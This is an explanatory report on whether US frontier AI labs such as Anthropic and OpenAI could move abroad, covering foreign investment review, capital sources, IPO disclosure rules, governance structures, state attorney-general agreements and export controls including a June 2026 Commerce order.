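At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. On other matters that go to shareholders, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes, according to Anthropic's S-1. If every outside investor voted to move Anthropic to Singapore, the founders could defeat the motion. But the founders would need few allies if they wanted to move, so the structure that protects Anthropic from foreign investors would also make American investors less able to keep it in the United States.

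An investor's nationality has little effect on where its money ends up. When Singapore's GIC buys new Anthropic shares, it gets a claim on future profits, and its dollars go to a Delaware company based in San Francisco, which spends most of them on chips and on data centres in the United States. Likewise, Mistral is still a French company after taking money from the American investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia.

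Foreign money can still influence where a lab builds its next data centre. While UAE investors were preparing to lead OpenAI's latest round, OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, a person familiar with the talks told CNBC. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in the same weeks on energy, investment and the use of AI in government. No known contract makes the investment depend on the computing deal, but a lab that hopes for further investment has a reason to accommodate its investors.

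In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. He worried that investors could gain soft power over Anthropic by holding out the prospect of joining later rounds. He proposed taking what money he could get without conditions and refusing any demands.

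### How the United States reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell. CFIUS looks at the rights an investor gets as well as the size of its stake.

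CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor has control if it can decide important matters for the company, whether through votes, board seats, a contract or some other means. Under the regulations, these matters include closing or relocating the company's production, operating or research facilities. A foreign fund with a contractual right to move a lab's research facilities abroad would therefore have control, even if it owned only a few percent of the lab.

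A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review some stakes that fall short of control in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review such a stake if it gives the investor a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, access to technical information that is not public, or a part in important decisions about the technology. A frontier lab probably counts as such a business, since the government treated two of Anthropic's models as controlled technology in June 2026. A foreign investor in which a government has a large interest must generally notify CFIUS before it buys 25 percent or more of the votes in such a business.

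A passive foreign investor can generally avoid review if it holds 10 percent or less of the votes, has none of these special rights and does not intend to influence the company. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI looks too large for this exemption, assuming its votes are proportional to its shares. Exceeding the limit does not by itself mean SoftBank controls OpenAI, but CFIUS could look at the facts and decide whether it does.

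CFIUS has acted against much smaller AI investments. In 2023 it reportedly forced a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. The fund had led a $25 million round.

These rules give both labs and foreign funds a reason to keep stakes passive. A lab gets its money sooner if the investor has no special rights, and the investor avoids an inquiry into its motives. But the investor would need those rights to move the lab, which is the main reason to think that foreign ownership at current levels does not loosen a lab's ties to the United States.

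However, CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, so it has no obvious role if a foreign state funds a new lab on its own soil and hires researchers away from American labs. Export controls might still restrict what those researchers could take with them or share.

### How much money is available elsewhere

If American investors refused to fund a lab that had moved, the lab would have to find the money elsewhere. The table compares several sources of capital with OpenAI's adjusted loss of about $44 billion a year. It includes the two American mega-rounds for scale.

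| Source | Approximate size | How long it would cover OpenAI's losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's round of September 2025 | $2 billion | 17 days |
| Anthropic's Series H | $65 billion | 18 months |
| All European venture investment in a typical recent year | $45 billion to $70 billion | 12 to 19 months |
| Everything in MGX, at its reported size | $100 billion | 27 months |
| OpenAI's round of early 2026 | $122 billion | 34 months |
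| Norway's sovereign wealth fund | $2 trillion | 46 years |

Mistral has been Europe's best-known attempt at a frontier lab. Its September 2025 round raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, and valued the company at €11.7 billion. A round ten times as large would fund OpenAI for less than six months. Mistral needs much less money partly because it trains with far less compute, and an American lab would lose its place at the frontier if it did the same.

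Estimates of European venture investment vary by method, but the common estimates are all far below what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026. OpenAI's $122 billion is about twice what all European start-ups combined receive in venture investment in a year. Some of the European total comes from American investors, who might hesitate to help a lab escape American rules.

Europe has far more wealth than these figures suggest. Dutch pension funds alone manage well over €1 trillion. But pension funds usually put only a small part of their money into young companies, and European venture firms are too small to invest tens of billions of dollars on their behalf. A European government could try to change this, but the change would probably come too late for a lab that has to pay suppliers every month.

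The Norwegian fund is the only one in the table large enough to pay for a frontier lab comfortably, but its rules restrict such an investment. It invests almost entirely in listed shares and bonds, with small amounts in property and renewable energy. It can buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list. Norway's parliament has also tried to keep the fund from becoming an instrument of industrial policy.

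That leaves the Gulf and Singapore. Outside estimates put the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority at around $1 trillion and the Qatar Investment Authority at more than $500 billion. MGX is much smaller. Clark and Weinberg's *OpenAI in Talks with UAE Investment Fund for $7 Billion Fundraising* described it as a $100 billion fund when OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $150 billion. MGX may have grown since, but OpenAI's valuation has increased more than fivefold.

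A lab that moved would need money for data centres as well as to cover its losses. At Monarch's price of about $51 billion per gigawatt, all of MGX's $100 billion would buy roughly two gigawatts of data centres, about a fifth of what Anthropic's April 2026 deals cover.

### OpenAI's search for Gulf money

OpenAI has tried twice in 2026 to raise large sums in the Gulf. These attempts are a better guide to how much Gulf funds will invest than the funds' total assets are.

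In January, Altman visited the Middle East to meet investors, including state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi, about a round of at least $50 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) gave that figure as the size of the entire round, while eWEEK's headline, *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East*, suggested that the whole sum would come from the region. When the round closed, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had provided $110 billion of the $122 billion. MGX and all the other investors supplied the remaining $12 billion, so Gulf funds contributed less than a tenth of the total.

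In the autumn OpenAI turned to the UAE for a leading role in its funding round. It first hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or as much as $1.5 trillion by one account. Some investors objected to the price, and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion. It also cut its target to $20 billion. At the end of October it had secured $11 billion and was considering an offer to wealthy individuals to help raise the rest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026).

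In November, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that a group of UAE investors that includes MGX expected to be the largest contributor to OpenAI's new funding round, with a commitment of several billion dollars. SoftBank was discussing an investment of a few hundred million dollars, a small fraction of the $30 billion it put into the previous round. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that OpenAI completed the first $11 billion but extended the deadline for the rest in early December.

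The round may have been slow because investors thought $1.25 trillion was too much, especially when they could buy Anthropic shares in the public sale in November, so it does not prove that the Gulf has run out of money. But several billion dollars would cover OpenAI's losses for only a month or two. The UAE investors were also buying into an American company with American suppliers. They would be taking a much larger risk on a company that had just stopped being American and given up its American suppliers.

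### Could a state fund pay for a move?

A venture firm has to earn a return for its clients within about ten years, but a state might accept years of losses to have a frontier lab on its territory, because it expects the lab to bring in skilled workers, strengthen its armed forces or give it influence over a technology it would otherwise have to import. Gulf funds regard AI as a "strategic asset", according to a Deloitte report cited by eWEEK.

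Abu Dhabi has also shown that it can invest large sums quickly. By eWEEK's count, its funds put $31 billion into French data centres and $40 billion into American ones within about a year. The $71 billion total is more than OpenAI would lose in a year at the third-quarter rate, but it probably overstates what Abu Dhabi paid, since announcements often include future spending and partners' money. For instance, MGX led a group of several investors that bought the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion.

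A wealthy state could therefore pay a lab's bills for a few years. It could also fund a new lab around a few dozen senior researchers and pay for more compute as the lab grew. That would cost far less than moving OpenAI, but the new lab would begin without OpenAI's customers or contracts and would need time to reach the frontier.

A fund that paid for a whole frontier lab would have to bet a very large share of its money on one company. If the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought ten gigawatts of data centres at Monarch's price, it would spend about half its portfolio on assets that lose value quickly. SoftBank has made a smaller commitment to OpenAI, and in 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to fund that commitment.

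Relying on one state would be dangerous for the lab too. OpenAI can currently turn to another investor if one loses interest. A lab with a single state backer could lose its funding if oil prices fell, a war broke out or the ruler changed his mind.

The backer would also have its own political conditions. It might want the lab to build models for its security services, keep its best models for local use or avoid subjects that embarrass the government. A lab that left the United States to escape testing requirements could end up under a government with more power over it and fewer legal limits on using that power.

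A friendly state that helped a lab leave against Washington's wishes would put its own relationship with the United States at risk. The UAE, for example, needs US export licences for the chips in its data centres, and its funds have tens of billions of dollars in American assets. Such a state would also risk losing the faster investment reviews that the Trump administration promised in February 2025 to allied countries whose investors keep their distance from US adversaries.

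Finally, the lab would find it harder to raise money from Americans again. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round partly because OpenAI buys their chips and cloud services. They would have less reason to invest in a lab that had moved away from their data centres, or that US export rules barred from buying their products. American funds without such ties might still invest, but they would ask for a lower valuation.

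How much lower depends heavily on the cost of compute. Rolfes estimated in June that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent to justify its $965 billion valuation. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. If the margin were below 35 percent, he put the company's fair value at $180 billion to $290 billion. By his method, which subtracts compute costs from revenue, Anthropic's margin was about 42 percent in the third quarter. A 12 percent increase in compute costs would have brought it below 35 percent, and a lab that had to rebuild its capacity abroad could easily face a larger increase.

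This is one analyst's model, and investors have since paid more for Anthropic than he thought it was worth, but they were buying a company with its American supply intact. At Rolfes's lower valuations, raising another $65 billion would mean selling 18 to 27 percent of the company, compared with less than 7 percent in May.

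## What a US stock market listing binds

Private investors funded most of the early growth of frontier labs, but the public stock market has more money. In 2026, two companies that train frontier models held *initial public offerings* (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. The banks that find the buyers, called underwriters, usually get an option to buy extra shares at the same price, so an IPO often raises more than the company first announces.

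SpaceX was the first to go public. On 11 June it raised $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each, more than double the previous record, Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion in 2019 (Bloomberg, *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time*, 2026). The underwriters then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $85.7 billion (Reuters, *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*, 2026). Because SpaceX owns xAI, its new shareholders own part of a frontier lab.

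Anthropic broke the record five months later, on 18 November, when it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 and had planned to offer only 825 million shares. The underwriters' option brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Public investors got roughly 6 percent of the company.

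After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public sale and the private sale to seven technology companies. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $12.5 billion of this was not new money, because it came from Google and AMD under earlier financing agreements, which shrank by the same amount. The $117 billion would still cover the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes under its contracts by September 2027, with about $46 billion left over.

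OpenAI is still private. In June it sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, which lets officials review the document before the public sees it. OpenAI said at the time that a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

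### Whether another exchange could raise as much

Companies do not normally raise sums this large on exchanges outside the United States. The table compares the two sales with approximate totals for all new listings on other exchanges in 2025, and with Saudi Aramco's sale in Riyadh.

| Sale or market | Amount raised |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $93.5 billion |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $85.7 billion |
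| All new listings in Hong Kong, 2025 | About $37 billion |
| Saudi Aramco in Riyadh, 2019 | $29.4 billion |
| All new listings in the euro area, 2025 | Less than $10 billion |
| All new listings in London, 2025 | About $3 billion |

Anthropic's public sale alone was about two and a half times what Hong Kong raised from new listings in a year, and about 30 times what London raised. Even in 2021, London's best year in over a decade, new listings there raised only about £17 billion.

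These totals show how much companies chose to sell in each place, which may be less than investors there would have bought. Aramco, for example, raised far more in Riyadh than the exchange usually handles. Investors can also buy shares across borders. SpaceX offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom at the same time as in the United States, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026). A lab that listed in London could likewise try to sell shares to Americans.

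A lab that listed only outside the United States would probably still raise less. Many American funds hold mainly American shares, and funds that track an index of American companies would have no reason to buy a lab that did not qualify for the index. Friar told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI's valuation would make it one of the 15 largest companies in the S&P 500, the best-known of these indexes. A dual listing in London, which British officials have proposed, would add a second group of investors while keeping the American ones.

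This matters more for OpenAI, which needs new money sooner than Anthropic does. But Anthropic may also want more, and a listed company can sell more shares quickly if its share price holds up.

### What a listed company must disclose

A listed American company must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports in between. It must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its business materially. Information is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A frontier lab's move abroad would affect its chips, staff and customers, so it could become material well before it was certain.

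US law does not require a company to announce every material plan as soon as its board starts to discuss it, so a board could study a move abroad in private for some time. But the company could not deny having such a plan, or describe its American operations in a way that the plan made misleading. It would also generally have four business days to report that it had signed or ended a major contract or changed its charter, the document that sets out its share classes and its directors' powers. If Anthropic ended its contract with Amazon so that it could move, investors and officials would know within a week.

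Moving the place of incorporation would require even more disclosure. Anthropic would have to send its shareholders a document explaining the transaction, its reasons and its risks, and then ask them to vote. A listed lab could therefore hardly complete a move in secret, though it could prepare one quietly.

Investors can sue over what a company tells them. If an S-1 contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, people who bought the shares can claim damages from the company without proving it meant to deceive them. For later statements, they must show intent or recklessness. The SEC can bring its own cases, and prosecutors can charge deliberate fraud.

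A US listing gives a lab a reason to be careful about what it says on safety. Anthropic's S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic nonetheless played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Investors could sue if Anthropic told them it had tested a model for dangerous abilities when it had not, and the shares fell once the truth came out. They would have no such claim if Anthropic openly told them that it would test less.

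### What a listing does not control

The SEC does not decide whether a company is safe, well run or worth its price. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". The SEC cannot order a safety test or stop a training run, although Friar said of being a public company that "the SEC is governing you". A danger to the public that would never cost the company money might not be material to investors.

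A US listing doesn't require a company to be based in the United States. Arm, the British chip designer, listed on Nasdaq in 2023 and kept its headquarters in Cambridge. TSMC is listed in New York and makes most of its chips in Taiwan. A lab could move to London and keep its Nasdaq listing, and American investors could still sue it for fraud over shares they had bought on that exchange.

A lab that takes its shares off Nasdaq would generally have to keep reporting to the SEC while it has 300 or more registered shareholders. Its US reporting duties could therefore continue even after it moved abroad.

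### The foreign private issuer test

A foreign company may be able to list under lighter rules as a *foreign private issuer*. It still files an annual report, but it can follow its home country's practice for much of what it publishes during the year. It is also exempt from the US rules on shareholder votes, though US fraud law applies to it in full.

To qualify, a company must first be organised under foreign law, so a Delaware company cannot be a foreign private issuer wherever its offices are. A foreign company then qualifies automatically if US residents hold half or less of its voting shares. If they hold more than half, it still qualifies unless at least one of these is true:

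- most of its executives, or most of its directors, are US citizens or residents;
- more than half of its assets are in the United States;
- it runs its business mainly from the United States.

Suppose a lab with mostly American owners and staff became an Irish company but changed nothing else. The table shows the result, and what would change if the lab also moved its head office and machines.

| Question | Only the incorporation moves | Head office and machines move too |
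| --- | --- | --- |
| Do US residents hold most of the votes? | Yes | Probably |
| Are most executives or directors US citizens or residents? | Yes | Probably, since citizens count wherever they live |
| Are most assets in the United States? | Yes | No |
| Does the lab run its business mainly from there? | Yes | No |
| Result | Same SEC rules as an American company | Probably the same rules |

A lab that moved only its incorporation abroad would fall far short of qualifying for the lighter rules. Even a lab that moved everything would not qualify if most of its shareholders were still American and most of its executives were still US citizens. To qualify, it would have to replace much of its leadership or wait until foreign investors owned enough of its shares.

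Anthropic may have an unusual way to qualify as a foreign private issuer, because the SEC lets a company with several classes of shares measure US ownership by voting power. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes, which is enough to put Anthropic over the limit while they live in the United States. If they moved abroad with the company, US residents might hold less than half of the votes, depending on how the SEC treated the founders' company. Anthropic would then qualify even if every public shareholder were American.

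A lab that left to avoid safety rules would only reduce its paperwork for investors somewhat. It also would not escape US corporate tax just by moving its incorporation, because section 7874 of the tax code generally treats the new foreign parent as American if the lab's old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it and the group has little real business in its new country.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

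Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
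| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors. Because the founders' single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally have no effect on the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Selling more shares cannot dilute the founders' majority, which ends only if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their company for 90 days. Investors often accept such terms from technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

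The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would weigh its public purpose against profit. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. Anthropic expects the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, such as making sure leaders check future models for catastrophic risks.

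*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be correct if the trust acts through the directors it elects, who can vote down a proposal that the trustees could not veto themselves.

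The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz adds that under the new structure the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them.

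Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and the listing greatly reduced the stake they need to do so. In a private company they must own 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's IPO valuation. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

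Shareholders would find it much harder to win such a suit than to bring one. Delaware courts generally accept how a board balances competing interests if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. A board that moved the company to a country with weaker safety rules could argue that the move would help the company stay at the frontier and so serve its purpose, though a shareholder might persuade a court otherwise.

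### Whether shareholders could force or block a move

Public shareholders could not force Anthropic to leave the United States. Under Delaware law, a company's board generally must approve a plan to reincorporate abroad before shareholders vote on it. Shareholders who wanted to move would therefore need the board's support, and the trust elects most of the board.

Public shareholders also could not normally block a move that the board and the founders supported. They would decide the matter only if a majority of the founders could not agree on how to vote their share, because those votes then generally split the same way as the Class A votes.

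The founders cannot move Anthropic by themselves either. Directors chosen by the trust could refuse to put a reincorporation to a vote, and the founders would then need the employees' help to override them. But the founders could vote down a reincorporation that those directors wanted.

A company's board and executives decide where to put its head office, staff and training runs. Shareholders generally have no right to vote on these decisions unless the plan involves selling nearly all of the company's assets. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 without moving its launch sites, and a lab could do the reverse by remaining a Delaware company while training its models abroad. The shareholder vote therefore protects a lab's place of incorporation, which matters less to a safety regulator than where the lab operates.

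Shareholders without enough votes to change a decision can still sell their shares, which can lower the price. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which may make them less sensitive to the price than most executives. But a lower price would also reduce the value of the shares Anthropic pays its staff, and the company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

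OpenAI's history suggests that such pressure can matter more than formal control. In November 2023, its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. A board that tried to move a lab abroad against the wishes of its staff and main investors might lose its authority just as quickly.

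### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, won promises about safety and location that no stock exchange requires. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit and wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money more easily. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either could have gone to court to stop the change.

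OpenAI had strong reasons to settle, because a long lawsuit could have made it miss SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025 and lose up to $20 billion. The attorneys general reached their agreements in late October, about nine weeks before the deadline. OpenAI's need for capital had given the states leverage they would not have had over a lab that had enough money and had not started as a charity.

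The pressure had already changed the plan. OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. After the two attorneys general intervened, it agreed to leave the non-profit in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the other main conditions:

- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
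- The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.

These conditions go further than anything in securities law because they give a named group of people the power to stop a release, but they depend on the non-profit's willingness to use that power. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Musk's lawyer called the settlement a "hastily arranged deal" that could not excuse unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and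 the judge dismissed his case.

The conditions will also shape any OpenAI listing. The non-profit must approve most new classes of shares that carry a vote on directors, so public investors may get as little say as they have at Anthropic. Both companies have Class N shares, but OpenAI's give the non-profit its control, while Anthropic's have almost no votes.

In the signed agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the non-profit and the company in California, but "subject to" the non-profit's ability to advance its mission and the directors' legal duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that those duties required a move, they could argue that the agreement allowed it. This commitment is weaker than the one reported in news summaries, including MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025),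 which said that OpenAI had agreed to remain in the state.

A later clause requires the non-profit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the important facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the non-profit's expense. The clause doesn't let the attorney general forbid the move, but three weeks would be enough time to ask a San Francisco court, which has jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement, to stop it.

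The promise applies equally to a move to Texas or London, so its purpose is to protect California's interests rather than to keep OpenAI in the United States. It covers only the company's headquarters, and the agreement does not limit where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's largest data centre project began in Texas.

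## How the US government can use these dependencies

California can demand three weeks' notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters, while the federal government can restrict what a lab would have to take with it or buy after it left. Most of these federal powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch require licences for exports that affect national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

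| What officials can stop | Main legal basis | State in December 2026 | Reach into American-owned data centres abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips leaving the country | Export Administration Regulations | Licence needed for China, the Gulf states and dozens of other countries, but not for most close allies | Yes, with an exemption for American companies in five countries |
| Models leaving the country | A letter to a named company under the same regulations | No standing control since November 2026 | Yes, if the letter covers foreigners everywhere |
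| Technology reaching foreign staff | The deemed export rule in the same regulations | In force, but lawyers dispute whether using a model counts | Yes, as an ordinary export |
| Cloud companies serving a customer | A November 2026 rule on remote access, and the emergency economic powers of 1977 | In force for large customers from China and other embargoed countries; other customers would need a new order | Yes |

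### Chips

On 19 November 2026, BIS restored an older list of countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips, including China, Russia and the Gulf states. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of chips reaching unintended buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its *foreign direct product rule*. This rule puts chips made abroad with American technology or software under US control, even if they never enter the United States. It covers the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so US law still applies to them in a data centre in Norway, regardless of who owns the building.

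American companies are exempt from the licence requirement for chips going to their own data centres in the five added countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, dates the first monthly reports to 1 December. The exemption depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A lab that moved to London would lose it for chips it bought itself, but could still rent chips in Malaysia from Amazon.

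Britain, Norway and most EU countries are not on the list, so under the current rules a lab would not ordinarily need a licence to ship its own machines to one of them. The government would have to impose a licence requirement first. It could do so quickly, because the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS can also notify a single company in writing that particular exports now need a licence.

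### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

The Biden administration tried to limit how much compute American companies could hold abroad. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy almost none, and more than 120 countries in between faced national caps. An American cloud company that wanted general permission to build in the middle group had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and close allies combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

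The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The replacement focuses on which countries and customers get the chips, and does not limit the share of compute that an American company may hold abroad. An American lab could therefore move most of its new capacity to Europe over several years without breaking an existing rule.

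### Models and foreign staff

The Diffusion Rule also created the first standing export control on *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and BIS removed it in November too. To stop a model from leaving the country today, officials would have to write to the lab, as they did to Anthropic in June.

A *deemed export* happens when a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's home country, so a lab could need a licence to show a Chinese engineer in San Francisco a file that it could not email to Beijing without one. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. A lab cannot avoid the rule by moving the engineer to an office abroad, because sharing the file there is an ordinary export.

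It is less clear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A person who types a question into Claude gets an answer, not the weights or the code. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes BIS's long-held view that foreigners who use software on an American server have not received an export, provided they cannot download the software or obtain its code. A Harvard Law Review essay discusses whether Commerce could have avoided this problem in June by adding the models to its list of controlled items. Five months later, BIS instead deleted the list's entry for weights.

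### Cloud services

In opinions in 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that selling cloud capacity was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy.

The November rule closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to an overseas data centre that will provide a large amount of compute to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, which is very few for a frontier lab. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

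The rule would not stop Amazon from serving a lab that had moved to London, because Britain is not under an arms embargo. To stop Amazon, the president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block American companies from doing business with the lab, at home or abroad.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to offer it only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. Days before Fable 5's release, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited but did not require developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them.

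Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, reportedly helped set off what followed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises press reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and took a concern about the model's safeguards to the White House. Some reports said the researchers had gone to Anthropic first. Amazon may simply have been alarmed. It had a lot to lose from a shutdown, since its stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also sells competing models and has invested in OpenAI, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy".

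At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would use or obtain the models. The letter also threatened criminal charges if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

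The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off that evening for everyone, including Americans. Checking the nationality of each person who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their own software, which automatically sends it requests for staff in several countries. In effect, Commerce used export law to recall a product from the domestic market, a power Congress had never directly given it.

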